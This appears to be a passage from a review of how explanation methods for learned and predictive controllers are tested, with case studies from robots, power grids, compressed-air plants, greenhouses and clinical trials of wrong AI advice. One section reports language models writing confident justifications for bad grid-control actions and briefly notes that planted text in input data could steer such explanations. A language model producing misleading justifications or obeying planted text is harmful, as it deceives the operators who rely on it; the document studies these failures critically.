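Both measures share the problem with blurred enemies, in that they can test the controller on inputs unlike any in its training data. As with the marginal version of SHAP, removing temperature from an overheating vessel's inputs leaves high pressure at normal temperature, a combination absent from training, so the controller's output is unreliable. An attribution can then score lower for failing to predict an erratic response that would never occur in operation. An attribution can also score unfairly high. Occlusion, for example, gets a perfect 1 by construction if the test uses the same reference values.

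Removal tests have a further limitation for controllers, because they remove an input for only one decision at a time. A pressure sensor that fails at noon is still broken at one o'clock, and by then the valve's earlier mistakes have changed conditions in the vessel.

### A fuzzy copy of a robot's steering

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, a preprint by Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), applies these measures to a trained controller. Its method approximates the controller near a chosen state with fuzzy rules. A typical rule applies when the speed is high and the angle is small, and computes the action with a linear formula. A speed can be partly "high", so several rules can be active at once to different degrees, and the method averages their formulas, weighted by how active each rule is. An input's score is its average coefficient in the active rules.

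The main test used a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that drives to a target past three obstacles. Its controller is a neural network with 14 inputs, trained by reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues explained how sharply the robot turned using five quantities: the distance and direction of the target, those of the nearest obstacle, and the robot's speed. They scored each method at 100 places in each of four obstacle layouts. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four layout averages. MAPLE is another method that relies on local models.

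| Method | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Fit of the copy ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.609–0.665 | 0.605–0.624 | 0.743–0.802 |
| SHAP | 0.540–0.590 | 0.586–0.600 | n/a |
| LIME | 0.452–0.519 | 0.566–0.603 | 0.235–0.294 |
| MAPLE | 0.369–0.444 | 0.584–0.608 | n/a |

Each method faced the same removal effects, so the different faithfulness scores also mean that the methods disagreed about what made this robot turn.

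The fuzzy rules beat LIME by at least 0.13 in every layout. LIME scores the inputs using a linear copy of the model, and the last column suggests that LIME did worse because this copy was poor. It accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in turning. The fuzzy rules' lead over SHAP was smaller, and in one layout it was 0.019, while scores typically varied by about 0.15 from place to place. Monotonicity barely distinguishes the methods. If the effects of the inputs simply add up, a random ranking would average about 0.5.

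A more serious difficulty is that the scores measure agreement with a kernel regression rather than with the controller itself. The controller cannot run on five derived quantities, since many different positions share the same five values, so Yin and colleagues computed the removal effects from the regression, which estimates the turn by averaging over similar examples. A high score is evidence that the explanation is faithful to the controller only as far as the regression imitates the controller well, including in the odd states that removal creates.

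Their other experiment is a better model for control engineers. It used a pendulum balanced on a cart, and this time Yin and colleagues put the explanation in charge. They compared how far the pendulum strayed from the path it took under the original controller:

| Copy of the controller | Error in predicted force | Error in pendulum angle over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all states | 103 | 0.0228 |
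| Trained near the starting state | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| The same, refined with data from all states | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| The same, then refined on whole runs | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

The second copy was twenty times as accurate as the first near the starting state, but it reproduced the run slightly less well because the pendulum soon left the region where that copy was accurate. Anyone who had checked only the predicted force would have picked the wrong explanation of the controller's behaviour over time.

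This test was easier than one on a plant would be, for two reasons. The pendulum's controller was itself built from fuzzy rules, which makes it easier for a fuzzy model to copy. Also, any feedback controller that balances the pole ends with the pole upright, so the copy and the original can produce similar runs while taking different actions.

Yin and colleagues did not have a real engineer use these explanations. They describe an imaginary one who wonders why the robot turned sharply and learns from the scores that it was avoiding an obstacle. But the obstacle's direction scored only slightly higher than the target's, at 0.0740 against 0.0708. Yin and colleagues also infer that the robot consistently turns harder when the obstacle is closer to straight ahead, but among the rules they quote for this part of the run, the one with the sharpest turn has the obstacle at a medium angle. Deleting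 the obstacle from the simulator and running the robot again would test whether the obstacle caused the turn.

### Language-model narratives about a power grid

In the same framework, a language model turns the scores and rules into a short report, which makes the explanation easier to read but no better supported. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested explanations of this kind against the actual state of a controller. The controller follows historical records of German electricity demand and adjusts generation by up to 5 megawatts (MW) an hour. It keeps an explicit estimate of demand, which the researchers could read at every step. A language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini) received that estimate, the latest reading, the forecast and the action, and wrote one sentence explaining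 the action to an operator.

They first falsified the data by adding 600 MW to ten readings in a row, which made the controller's estimate wrong by up to 490 MW, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from that period included any doubt about the readings. At the last of the ten steps, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", although true demand was 52,180 MW, below the forecast of 52,300 MW.

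That sentence was faithful because it correctly reported the controller's estimate and action, but the estimate was wrong. A perfect score on every measure of faithfulness would not have protected the operator, who needs to know about the grid as well as the controller. It is less clear how poorly the language models detect such errors. The controller's estimate is normally off by about 403 MW, so a 600 MW error may be hard for anyone to notice. Raval and colleagues did not test larger errors or compare the models with a simple statistical alarm.

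The second failure was that the language models often justified bad actions. For each model, Raval and colleagues picked 20 cases in which the controller moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, even though its own planner rated an action in the same direction as demand more highly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 of their 20 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The figures in these explanations were accurate, but the conclusion that the action made sense was wrong.

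There are several reasons to be cautious about the rates of 80% and 95%. Raval and colleagues asked the language model why the controller chose the action, which encourages a justification, and told it not to dwell on the mathematics, though a vendor could easily write the same prompt for a real control room. The cases all come from about eight days of data, and Raval and colleagues have no adequate record of how they selected them. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

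A third kind of failure is a security problem. An attacker could steer the explanation by planting text in the data that accompanies the readings, though how well this worked varied between language models.

Raval and colleagues did not show any of these sentences to an operator. They assume that a fluent but wrong account would mislead operators, and they acknowledge that much of their argument depends on this assumption.

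### Failures that develop over many steps

Each of those explanations covered one hour, but the effect of the false readings built up over ten. Many plant failures develop this way. Suppose a controller cools the vessel from a tank of chilled water and, from ten in the morning, keeps the valve slightly wider open than necessary. The vessel stays cool until three in the afternoon, when the tank is empty, the temperature climbs, and the controller opens the valve fully to no effect. An attribution for that last action correctly identifies temperature as the reason for it, but doesn't help find the cause of the failure, which was the valve setting over the previous five hours.

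Most research on locating such failures concerns language-model agents, which carry out tasks through a series of messages and software commands. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs with hundreds of steps in which a single early decision causes the failure. In coding tasks, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a wrong decision at step 7 may go unnoticed until the program fails its tests much later, so checking only the final steps misses the cause.

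Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared attribution with a direct reading of the record of each run. They gave an agent 50 airline customer-service tasks, and another language model then marked each run for six kinds of error. Losing track of the situation, for example by acting on outdated information, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with this error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The sample is small, and the percentages correspond to 19 failures and 31 successes, whereas the summary of results lists 22 and 28.

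They next trained a simple model to predict success from the six marks and ran SHAP on it. SHAP identified the kinds of error that mattered most across all runs, but not where any particular run had gone wrong. This is hardly surprising, because the marks don't record when an error occurred, and SHAP was explaining the simple model, not the agent. Chaduvula and colleagues are right about the limitation, but their experiment illustrates it more than it tests it. Computing an attribution at every step would make a fairer comparison, though someone would still have to decide which step to look at.

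A partial solution is to widen what counts as an input. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) assigns responsibility to earlier messages, tool results and stored memories instead of the features of one input. In a plant, the equivalents would be past readings, past valve movements and the operator's entries.

Engineers have an advantage here because they can replay the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) notes that replay needs a deterministic environment, where the same actions always lead to the same result. A plant simulator can be deterministic if the engineer fixes its random numbers. She can then change one action, run the rest again and see whether the failure disappears.

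In the tank example, if each hour's action wasted a fifth of the missing water, correcting one action only delays the failure. The engineer then has to change several actions together, or estimate how much future reward each one lost, as in the corridor task. If the value function used for that estimate ignores the water level, the estimate will show no error in any hour of the morning.

### What a convincing test needs

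To test an explanation method convincingly, testers would start with controllers whose faults they know. They could train some valve policies that use only pressure and others that use both sensors, then confirm the difference by changing each reading, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with their hospital tag. The person or software reading the explanations should not know which sensors each policy uses or what kind of fault to expect.

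The reader then has to commit to a prediction that could turn out false, such as "If the pressure sensor sticks at normal while the vessel heats up, the valve will stay below 30%." Testers can check that prediction, but "Pressure is important" is too vague to test. They should run the real controller, not a regression fitted to it, and let the simulated plant respond for as long as a failure takes to develop. The test changes should be ones that can happen in the plant, such as a blocked pipe, a hotter feed or a stuck sensor. Testers should include a physically impossible combination of readings if a sensor fault could cause it, but not merely because a formula requires a missing value.

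Scoring should count false alarms as well as faults found, and report dangerous states separately from normal running. Attributions should also be compared with random scores, since Cardozo and colleagues showed that a measure that seems reasonable can fail to distinguish random scores from ideal ones. A tougher comparison is with no explanation at all. If running the controller with each sensor stuck in turn finds the same faults, the engineer doesn't need the attribution.

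## What control engineers report from using these methods

Engineers who apply explanation methods to a plant usually train one controller, compute explanations for it and judge whether these make engineering sense. They seldom deliberately introduce a fault first to see whether the explanations expose it. Their publications resemble medical case reports, which describe what happened when a doctor tried a treatment but include no untreated patients for comparison.

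### A compressed-air plant

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the compressed-air system of a tool factory. The system has three 30-kilowatt compressors, one that switches on or off and two that run at variable speeds, and about 5 cubic metres of storage. The controller has to supply enough air, keep the pressure under 8 bar and avoid wasting electricity on unneeded pressure.

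They trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator built from the ideal gas law and two weeks of factory measurements. The controller reads the pressure, the current level of each compressor and a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds. Its reward subtracts the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. As printed, this reward is highest when every compressor is off, because it has no penalty for low pressure. The trained controller does supply air, so the software presumably contains another rule that isn't in the paper.

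On one representative day of recorded demand, the learned controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one. Bezold and colleagues left testing on more days for later work and focused on explaining the policy.

They first ran the controller on chosen inputs without computing any attributions. They held the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. The output rose smoothly with one compressor, but with three it rose in jumps as further machines came on. These curves are the most direct evidence in the paper because they show what the controller does, although they leave out the low pressures at which a factory would run short of air.

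Next came the gradients, averaged in absolute size over 800 random states. Pressure had the largest gradient in every configuration. Bezold and colleagues then computed SHAP scores for 120 states, with 1,024 random states as background, and examined them in four ways:

- Overall, pressure had the largest average score, usually followed by the first forecast value.
- Plotted against the readings, the scores showed a pattern close to a straight line. Low pressure pushed the compressors' output up and high pressure pushed it down.
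- For single decisions, they combined low, nominal and high pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% of demand. Pressure and the first forecast value dominated most of the nine cases.
- Over time, they varied demand while holding the pressure fixed, then did the reverse, and recomputed the scores at every step.

They concluded that the policy appears physically plausible, safe and able to anticipate demand, because the scores agreed with the physics of compressed air and mostly agreed with the gradients. They also wanted more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical use.

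Bezold and colleagues used SHAP to explain a single number, the sum of the commands to all the compressors. If an input shifts load from one compressor to another, the sum stays the same and the input gets no credit for the shift. The current compressor levels are the inputs most likely to have this effect, so their low scores don't establish that they play the "secondary role" that Bezold and colleagues assign to them.

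The network also has a memory component, an LSTM, that lets earlier readings affect the current action. Bezold and colleagues do not say what this memory contained when they computed scores for isolated random states. The controller may respond differently to the same reading if pressure has been rising for an hour.

### Explaining a controller that plans

Many plants already use model predictive control, which needs no learned policy. At each step, the controller uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of actions by solving

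$$\min_{u}\;\Big[L_{\text{end}}(x_H)+\sum_{k<H}L(x_k,u_k)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k,w_k)\quad\text{and}\quad g_i(x_k,u_k,w_k)\le c_i\ \text{for every limit } i.$$

The plan $u$ covers $H$ steps. At step $k$, $x_k$ is the predicted state, $u_k$ the action and $w_k$ the forecast of outside influences such as sunshine. The functions $L$ and $L_{\text{end}}$ give the penalties for each step and for the final state, $f$ is the plant model, and each $g_i$ is a quantity that must not exceed its limit $c_i$. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the plant again and solves a new problem.

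Such a controller can act before a problem occurs. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) give the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C, where the controller turns on the cooling because it predicts 28 °C three steps later. An attribution based on current readings would miss this reason. SHAP can score forecasts when they are inputs, as it did for the compressed-air controller, so the paper's claim that LIME and SHAP cannot capture such reasoning at all is too strong. But even a high score for the forecast would not identify the limit that the plan was meant to satisfy.

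The optimisation itself contains that information. A limit *binds* when the plan runs right up against it. For each limit $g_i\le c_i$, the solver can return a multiplier

$$\lambda_i=-\frac{\partial J^*}{\partial c_i},$$

the rate at which the best achievable cost $J^*$ would fall if someone relaxed the limit. A limit that doesn't bind has a multiplier of zero.

Hierarchical Causal Abduction builds its explanations from these multipliers and from repeated planning:

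1. It selects the limits whose multipliers exceed a threshold and takes the one with the largest multiplier relative to its threshold.
2. It removes that limit and solves the problem again. If the first action changes and the new plan breaks the removed limit, the method accepts the limit as the reason for the action.
3. If no limit passes, it checks in turn whether most alternative actions were infeasible, whether the action prevents a predicted violation, whether it saves more than 5% in cost, and whether it fits patterns in past data. The first reason with enough support becomes the explanation.
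4. It adds context from a hand-built graph of physical effects and from delayed correlations in the plant's records. A language model then writes the result as text.

Step 2 tests faithfulness by changing the controller's problem and checking whether the action changes too. It can miss a reason when two limits would each force the same action, since removing only one leaves the action unchanged. It also does not check whether the controller's model is accurate. If the model overestimates how fast the greenhouse heats up, the explanation will correctly describe why the controller chose the action but will still be wrong about the greenhouse.

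In the greenhouse test, the comfort ranges for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide are penalties in the objective function rather than limits, so they have no multipliers. The method instead removes one penalty at a time and recomputes the plan. Naagarajan and colleagues illustrate it with a controller that turns on the heating at 05:30. LIME attributed the decision to low temperatures inside and outside, while their method showed that the temperature would otherwise fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30 and violate the "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C.

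That explanation is more informative, but it contains an error. The same paper describes 18 °C as the bottom of the greenhouse's comfort range and 14 °C as the safety limit. An operator reading the explanation would think that the heating had prevented a safety violation, when the greenhouse would still have been 3.5 degrees above the limit without the heating.

### What agreement with experts measures

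Naagarajan and colleagues compared the methods on the greenhouse, on a building's energy use, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely a generated explanation matches a human-annotated reference in meaning and facts.

| Test | Hierarchical Causal Abduction | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.478 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
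| Building | 0.394 | 0.225 | 0.206 |
| Chemical process | 0.406 | 0.356 | 0.308 |

Their headline improvement over LIME, about 54%, comes from the greenhouse, where they had also tuned the method's settings. On the chemical process, the improvement was 14%. When they adjusted the multiplier thresholds to each site, the new method's scores on held-out test data rose to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical process. The gain from this adjustment is large, so an engineer can't expect good explanations at a new plant without tuning the method there.

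These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness. If the reference explanation for an action cites a limit and a forecast, a list of sensor weights cannot match it well, even if the list describes the controller accurately. The scores would measure faithfulness better if the annotators had established each reason by changing the optimisation and solving it again, but Naagarajan and colleagues do not report that the annotators did this.

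They separately report faithfulness, the share of statements in an explanation that the current state or the multipliers support. Their method scored 0.312 for the greenhouse, 0.000 for the building and 0.092 for the chemical process. They reasonably object that a true statement about tomorrow's weather would count against the method. That objection explains the building's zero less well, because the building has hard limits, and statements about the multipliers on those limits would have counted as supported.

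A better indication is that the thresholds separated binding limits from the others with 96% to 98% accuracy in the building and the chemical process. The paper does not report how often removing the limit named in the explanation changed the action across all 176 test scenarios, which would be the most useful figure.

Seven experts (four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists) also rated the explanations, giving them an average of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness. They barely agreed with one another about accuracy, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In direct comparisons, they preferred the new method to LIME 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the criterion. These results are a limited measure of "agreement with experts" because the experts disagreed among themselves and could judge only whether an explanation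 seemed right for the situation on their screens.

The method also sometimes fails at the task that motivated it. Naagarajan and colleagues report that it misclassified preventive actions as reactions to current conditions at a rate of up to 45% in the greenhouse, but they don't make clear what the percentage is a share of. The method cannot yet explain learned policies such as the compressed-air controller, because it needs access to an explicit optimisation problem.

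### One aircraft and a fixed no-fly zone

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) studies a much smaller problem than real air traffic. One simulated aircraft crosses a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square from top to bottom, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. At each step, the agent turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right or keeps its heading. Its network has six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

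Mehmeti and colleagues computed the gradient of the highest predicted reward with respect to each input at each step of one successful flight. The zone's coordinates had the largest gradients between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, and the inputs describing the target had the largest during the final approach. The researchers took this to mean that the agent concentrated first on safety and then on its goal. They didn't test this interpretation by changing an input, and no air traffic controller took part.

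Their interpretation has two problems. The gradient explains the agent's forecast of reward, not its choice of turn. More seriously, the no-fly zone never moved, so the network could learn to avoid that part of the map without using the zone's coordinates to locate it. A large gradient for those coordinates shows how the forecast would change if the zone were slightly elsewhere, but training never included such a case and so could not correct errors in that forecast.

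An easy test would be to move the zone five miles to one side and repeat the flight. If the aircraft still steered around the old location, the map's apparent explanation of obstacle avoidance would be wrong. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add counterfactual explanations and more realistic traffic.

### Readable policies for high-speed flow

Engineers want to control the air around fast aircraft, for example to stop shock waves from oscillating over a wing. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (Jagtap, 2026) reviews this work and argues for policies that people can inspect. It reports no new experiment. Nearly all the learned controllers in the review exist only in simulation, where a learning algorithm can exploit the simulator's errors. A shock is an abrupt jump in pressure, but a coarse simulation may smear it over a wider region. The controller may then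 learn to control the smeared shock and fail on the real one.

Jagtap describes several ways to make a policy readable. The policy can act on quantities that engineers already use, such as the position of the shock, instead of raw sensor signals. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network builds its output from curves that an engineer can plot and compare with a conventional control law, though researchers have barely tried it for such flows. A conventional controller can also remain the main controller while the learned part makes only small, bounded corrections. All of these restrict what the policy can do. For example, a policy that acts on the shock's position cannot respond to anything the position does not capture.

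For policies that remain opaque, Jagtap suggests comparing attributions with the physics of the flow. High scores for pressure sensors near the foot of the shock would suggest that the policy responds to the instability it is meant to control, and high scores for sensors in an uninformative part of the flow that it exploits an artefact. But a smeared shock is in much the same place as a real one, so a policy that relies on the smearing could easily pass this check.

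Two of Jagtap's other proposals are stronger. The first is to check the explanation by disabling the sensors it marks as important and confirming that control gets worse, then disabling the supposedly irrelevant ones and confirming that it does not. The second is to repeat the analysis on a more accurate simulator, which can expose a policy that depends on numerical errors, and eventually in experiments.

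### How many hidden faults the explanations found

None of the reports on the compressed-air controller, the three predictive-control tests or the air traffic agent describes a fault that an explanation revealed after ordinary testing had missed it, and Jagtap's review of flow control gives no example either. This doesn't prove that explanations can't find such faults, since the studies were mostly designed to show that a working controller behaves sensibly. In the closest case, researchers read a decision tree and noticed that the Pong controller was tracking its opponent's paddle.

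Engineers have found faults in learned controllers by other means. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes a search for network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than simple hand-written rules. The search showed that one controller tended to send small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. Comparing the learned controller with the rules step by step also shows where their decisions diverged and what the better rule did, which gives engineers an explanation they can act on.

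Other faults enter through the training software. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines faults that corrupt training without causing an error message or an odd learning curve. In 888 of 900 runs with such faults, the trained network differed from the one a fault-free run produced from the same random seed. The developers found many of the real faults on their list by checking records against each other or running controlled comparisons.

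Explanation methods could be tested directly against these techniques. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) sets up such a test by planting faults in agents, such as a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes an agent settle for small rewards nearby. It then judges each method by whether it helps someone repair the agent, not by whether its charts look sensible.

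### Accepting what one expected to see

Most of the engineers checked their explanations against known physics. This is a weak test because a faulty controller can easily pass it. For example, almost any controller trained to regulate pressure will respond strongly to pressure, even one that fails when a sensor sticks.

An attribution that matches an engineer's expectations can be weak evidence that a controller is sound, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a controller is sound, and that pressure gets the top attribution score in 95% of sound controllers and 85% of faulty ones. If pressure comes first, her confidence should rise to 91%. If another input comes first, it should fall to 75%. The surprising result is far more informative, provided she doesn't explain it away.

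In the compressed-air study, Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP scores for a controller after only five rounds of training. The level of the first compressor scored highest, and they wrote that SHAP had "incorrectly identified" it as the most relevant input. But SHAP scores describe the network being analysed, and a barely trained network may depend most on that input. They could have tested this by changing the compressor's level and watching the controller's commands. Instead, they concluded that attributions are informative only once the policy performs reasonably well, which would rule out using them on the controllers that most need debugging.

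The fully trained controller also gave unexpected results. In one configuration, SHAP still ranked the first compressor's level above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked them the other way round. Bezold and colleagues attributed the compressor levels' higher scores to interactions between inputs. When they varied the pressure over time, its scores stayed positive, although high pressure had received large negative scores in the earlier plots. The two results are compatible if the pressure never rose far enough in the second test, but Bezold and colleagues do not discuss this and count the second result as further support for the policy. They were more careful about a counterintuitive score for the fixed-speed compressor, for which they offered a possible reason and called for further investigation.

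Sometimes researchers check whether an explanation matches expectations instead of testing whether it is faithful to the model. In *Bridging the Gap*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, Amin (2026) used SHAP on a model that predicts wear in power-station pumps, for condition monitoring rather than control. Few specialists were available to assess the explanations, so Amin compared them with established knowledge about pumps and presented this as support for the claim that they reflected the model's true behaviour. An accurate explanation would have failed this comparison if the model had learned a shortcut, as with the valve policy that used pressure alone.

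### Explanations in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. For the compressor controller, one claim might be that the pressure never exceeds 8 bar. SHAP scores for 120 random states cannot establish that. Low scores are riskier still if an assessor treats them as a reason to skip tests. A claim that the plant can tolerate the loss of a compressor-level signal needs simulated runs in which that signal fails.

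Predictive control gives an assessor more to check, because its limits are written into the optimization problem. She can read there that the greenhouse has a hard limit of 14 °C, regardless of what the generated explanation calls a safety constraint. Recorded multipliers can also help investigators reconstruct which limits affected an action before an accident. The safety case would still need separate evidence that the plant model is accurate and that the solver finds an acceptable plan in time.

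In the review, Jagtap expects inspectable policies to be easier to certify, but mostly asks for evidence from tests. Jagtap recommends that engineers try the controller on different simulators, concentrate on conditions near the edge of safe operation, connect it to real hardware and then test it in a wind tunnel. A conventional controller should also be able to override it near that edge.

Attributions are more useful in a safety case for raising doubts about a controller than for showing that it is safe. If a sensor that should be irrelevant gets a high score, the team has to find out why before relying on the controller, and should record its tests and their results in the safety case. If the scores look right, the team should still run the planned tests unchanged.

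## Experiments in which people received wrong advice with an explanation

An explanation on an operator's screen improves safety only if it makes the operator more likely to reject wrong advice. Many studies report only the overall accuracy of people's decisions, which can rise even when people accept wrong advice more often.

### Higher accuracy with fewer failures caught

Suppose an advisory system chooses between two actions and is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, operators follow 75% of the right advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice but reject only 30% of the wrong advice. Over 1,000 decisions this gives:

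| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 800) | 600 | 720 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 200) | 120 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 720 (72%) | 780 (78%) |
| Failures missed | 80 | 140 |

Accuracy rises by 6 percentage points while the share of failures caught halves. The formula shows why:

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,f+(1-p)\,r,$$

where $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $f$ the share of right advice that people follow, and $r$ the share of wrong advice that they reject. The more reliable the system, the less $r$ counts. If the advice is right 99% of the time, operators who used to reject 60% of the wrong advice and now reject none of it lose only 0.6 points of accuracy.

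In the table, explanations prevent 120 needless rejections but add 60 missed failures. They therefore do harm overall if a missed failure is more than twice as harmful as a needless rejection, which is plausible in a chemical plant. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge the explanations, because someone who accepted every recommendation would score 80%, more than either group, and catch no failures. The rejection rate for wrong advice is not enough either, because someone who rejected every recommendation would catch every failure. An experiment has to report the rejection rates for both wrong and correct advice.

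Some studies cannot show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the advice was correct, which it acknowledges as a limitation. An explanation that persuaded people to accept any advice would therefore have appeared effective in this study.

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. These averages don't show whether the map helped or hurt when the prediction was wrong.

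### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested wrong advice on 38 intensive care physicians, the kind of people who would receive it in practice. The physicians came one at a time to a simulated ward at Imperial College London, with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose the next hour's dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the physician could revise the prescription.

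The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. This measures safety better than agreement does, because a physician may prefer a different dose without thinking the recommended one is dangerous.

The researchers, not an AI, wrote the recommendations. Each physician received four safe and two unsafe ones, which made 228 trials in total, 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The first recommendation was always safe so that the physicians could develop some trust in the system. The physicians had heard that it had done well on past records but nobody had yet evaluated it on new patients.

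Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting the cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe doses to 92%. The abstract overstates the result by describing all 92% as rejected, when some were only requests for help. Physicians asked for senior help in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation, in 57% after an unsafe one and in 36% after a safe one. They would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses go ahead, about six of them without asking for a second opinion.

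The 29% is harder to judge because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient with sepsis, and these physicians prescribed very different doses given the same information. They may have had good reasons to stop some of the "safe" recommendations.

The physicians' own noradrenaline prescriptions also shifted more after unsafe recommendations, by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. The physicians most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for help. In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had stopped the unsafe recommendation then allowed it.

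The study cannot say what the explanations contributed to any of this. Every physician saw all four of them at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, based on the system's $Q$-values
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five most important inputs
- the three training cases with the most influence on the recommendation

No group saw the recommendation alone, so the effect of the explanations on the stopping rate is unknown. The unsafe doses were also extreme. In one scenario, the system recommended much more noradrenaline for a patient with leaky heart valves and already raised blood pressure. A specialist can refuse that after looking at the patient, without an explanation. Festor and colleagues accept that their choice of doses may have inflated the stopping rate. Participants were also under no time pressure, unlike nuclear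 crews and air traffic controllers in many situations.

### Where the physicians looked

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted physicians' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. The screen with the AI's recommendation and explanations drew an average of 962 fixations in unsafe trials and 704 in safe ones. The explanations themselves drew an average of 94 in unsafe trials and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

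Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to "rescue" the physicians, but this is a stronger conclusion than their data support. Fixations on the explanations rose by about a quarter, and they calculated that their sample was too small to detect a difference reliably. Gaze is also an indirect measure of use, because a physician can take in a list of five inputs at a glance or stare at it without understanding it.

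Physicians did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, so there was no outward sign that they were trying to find out what had gone wrong. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but a physician's rating did not predict how much he or she looked at them. A hospital that surveys its staff about an explanation display may therefore learn very little about whether they use it.

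### Diagnoses from deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared AI predictions with and without explanations, which the intensive care study had not done. They showed predictions to 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states and randomly chose half of them to see explanations as well. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, then six with it, of which three had predictions from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one.

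The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The model's explanation, a heat map on the X-ray, could highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia.

The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of help:

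| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better, so they may have helped modestly. They did not recover the whole loss, since the confidence interval for the loss with heat maps was 4.9 to 13.2 points.

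This result is more troubling than a failure caused by bad explanations, because the heat maps apparently correctly showed that the model was relying on an irrelevant part of the image, and the clinicians still followed it. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, work out that the model was judging the patient's age, and conclude that its pneumonia score was worthless. A plain warning that the score depended mainly on age would have spared the clinicians most of that reasoning, but the trial didn't test one. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, attributions also didn't help people who didn't know what fault to look for.

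### Drone alerts and abandoned judgments

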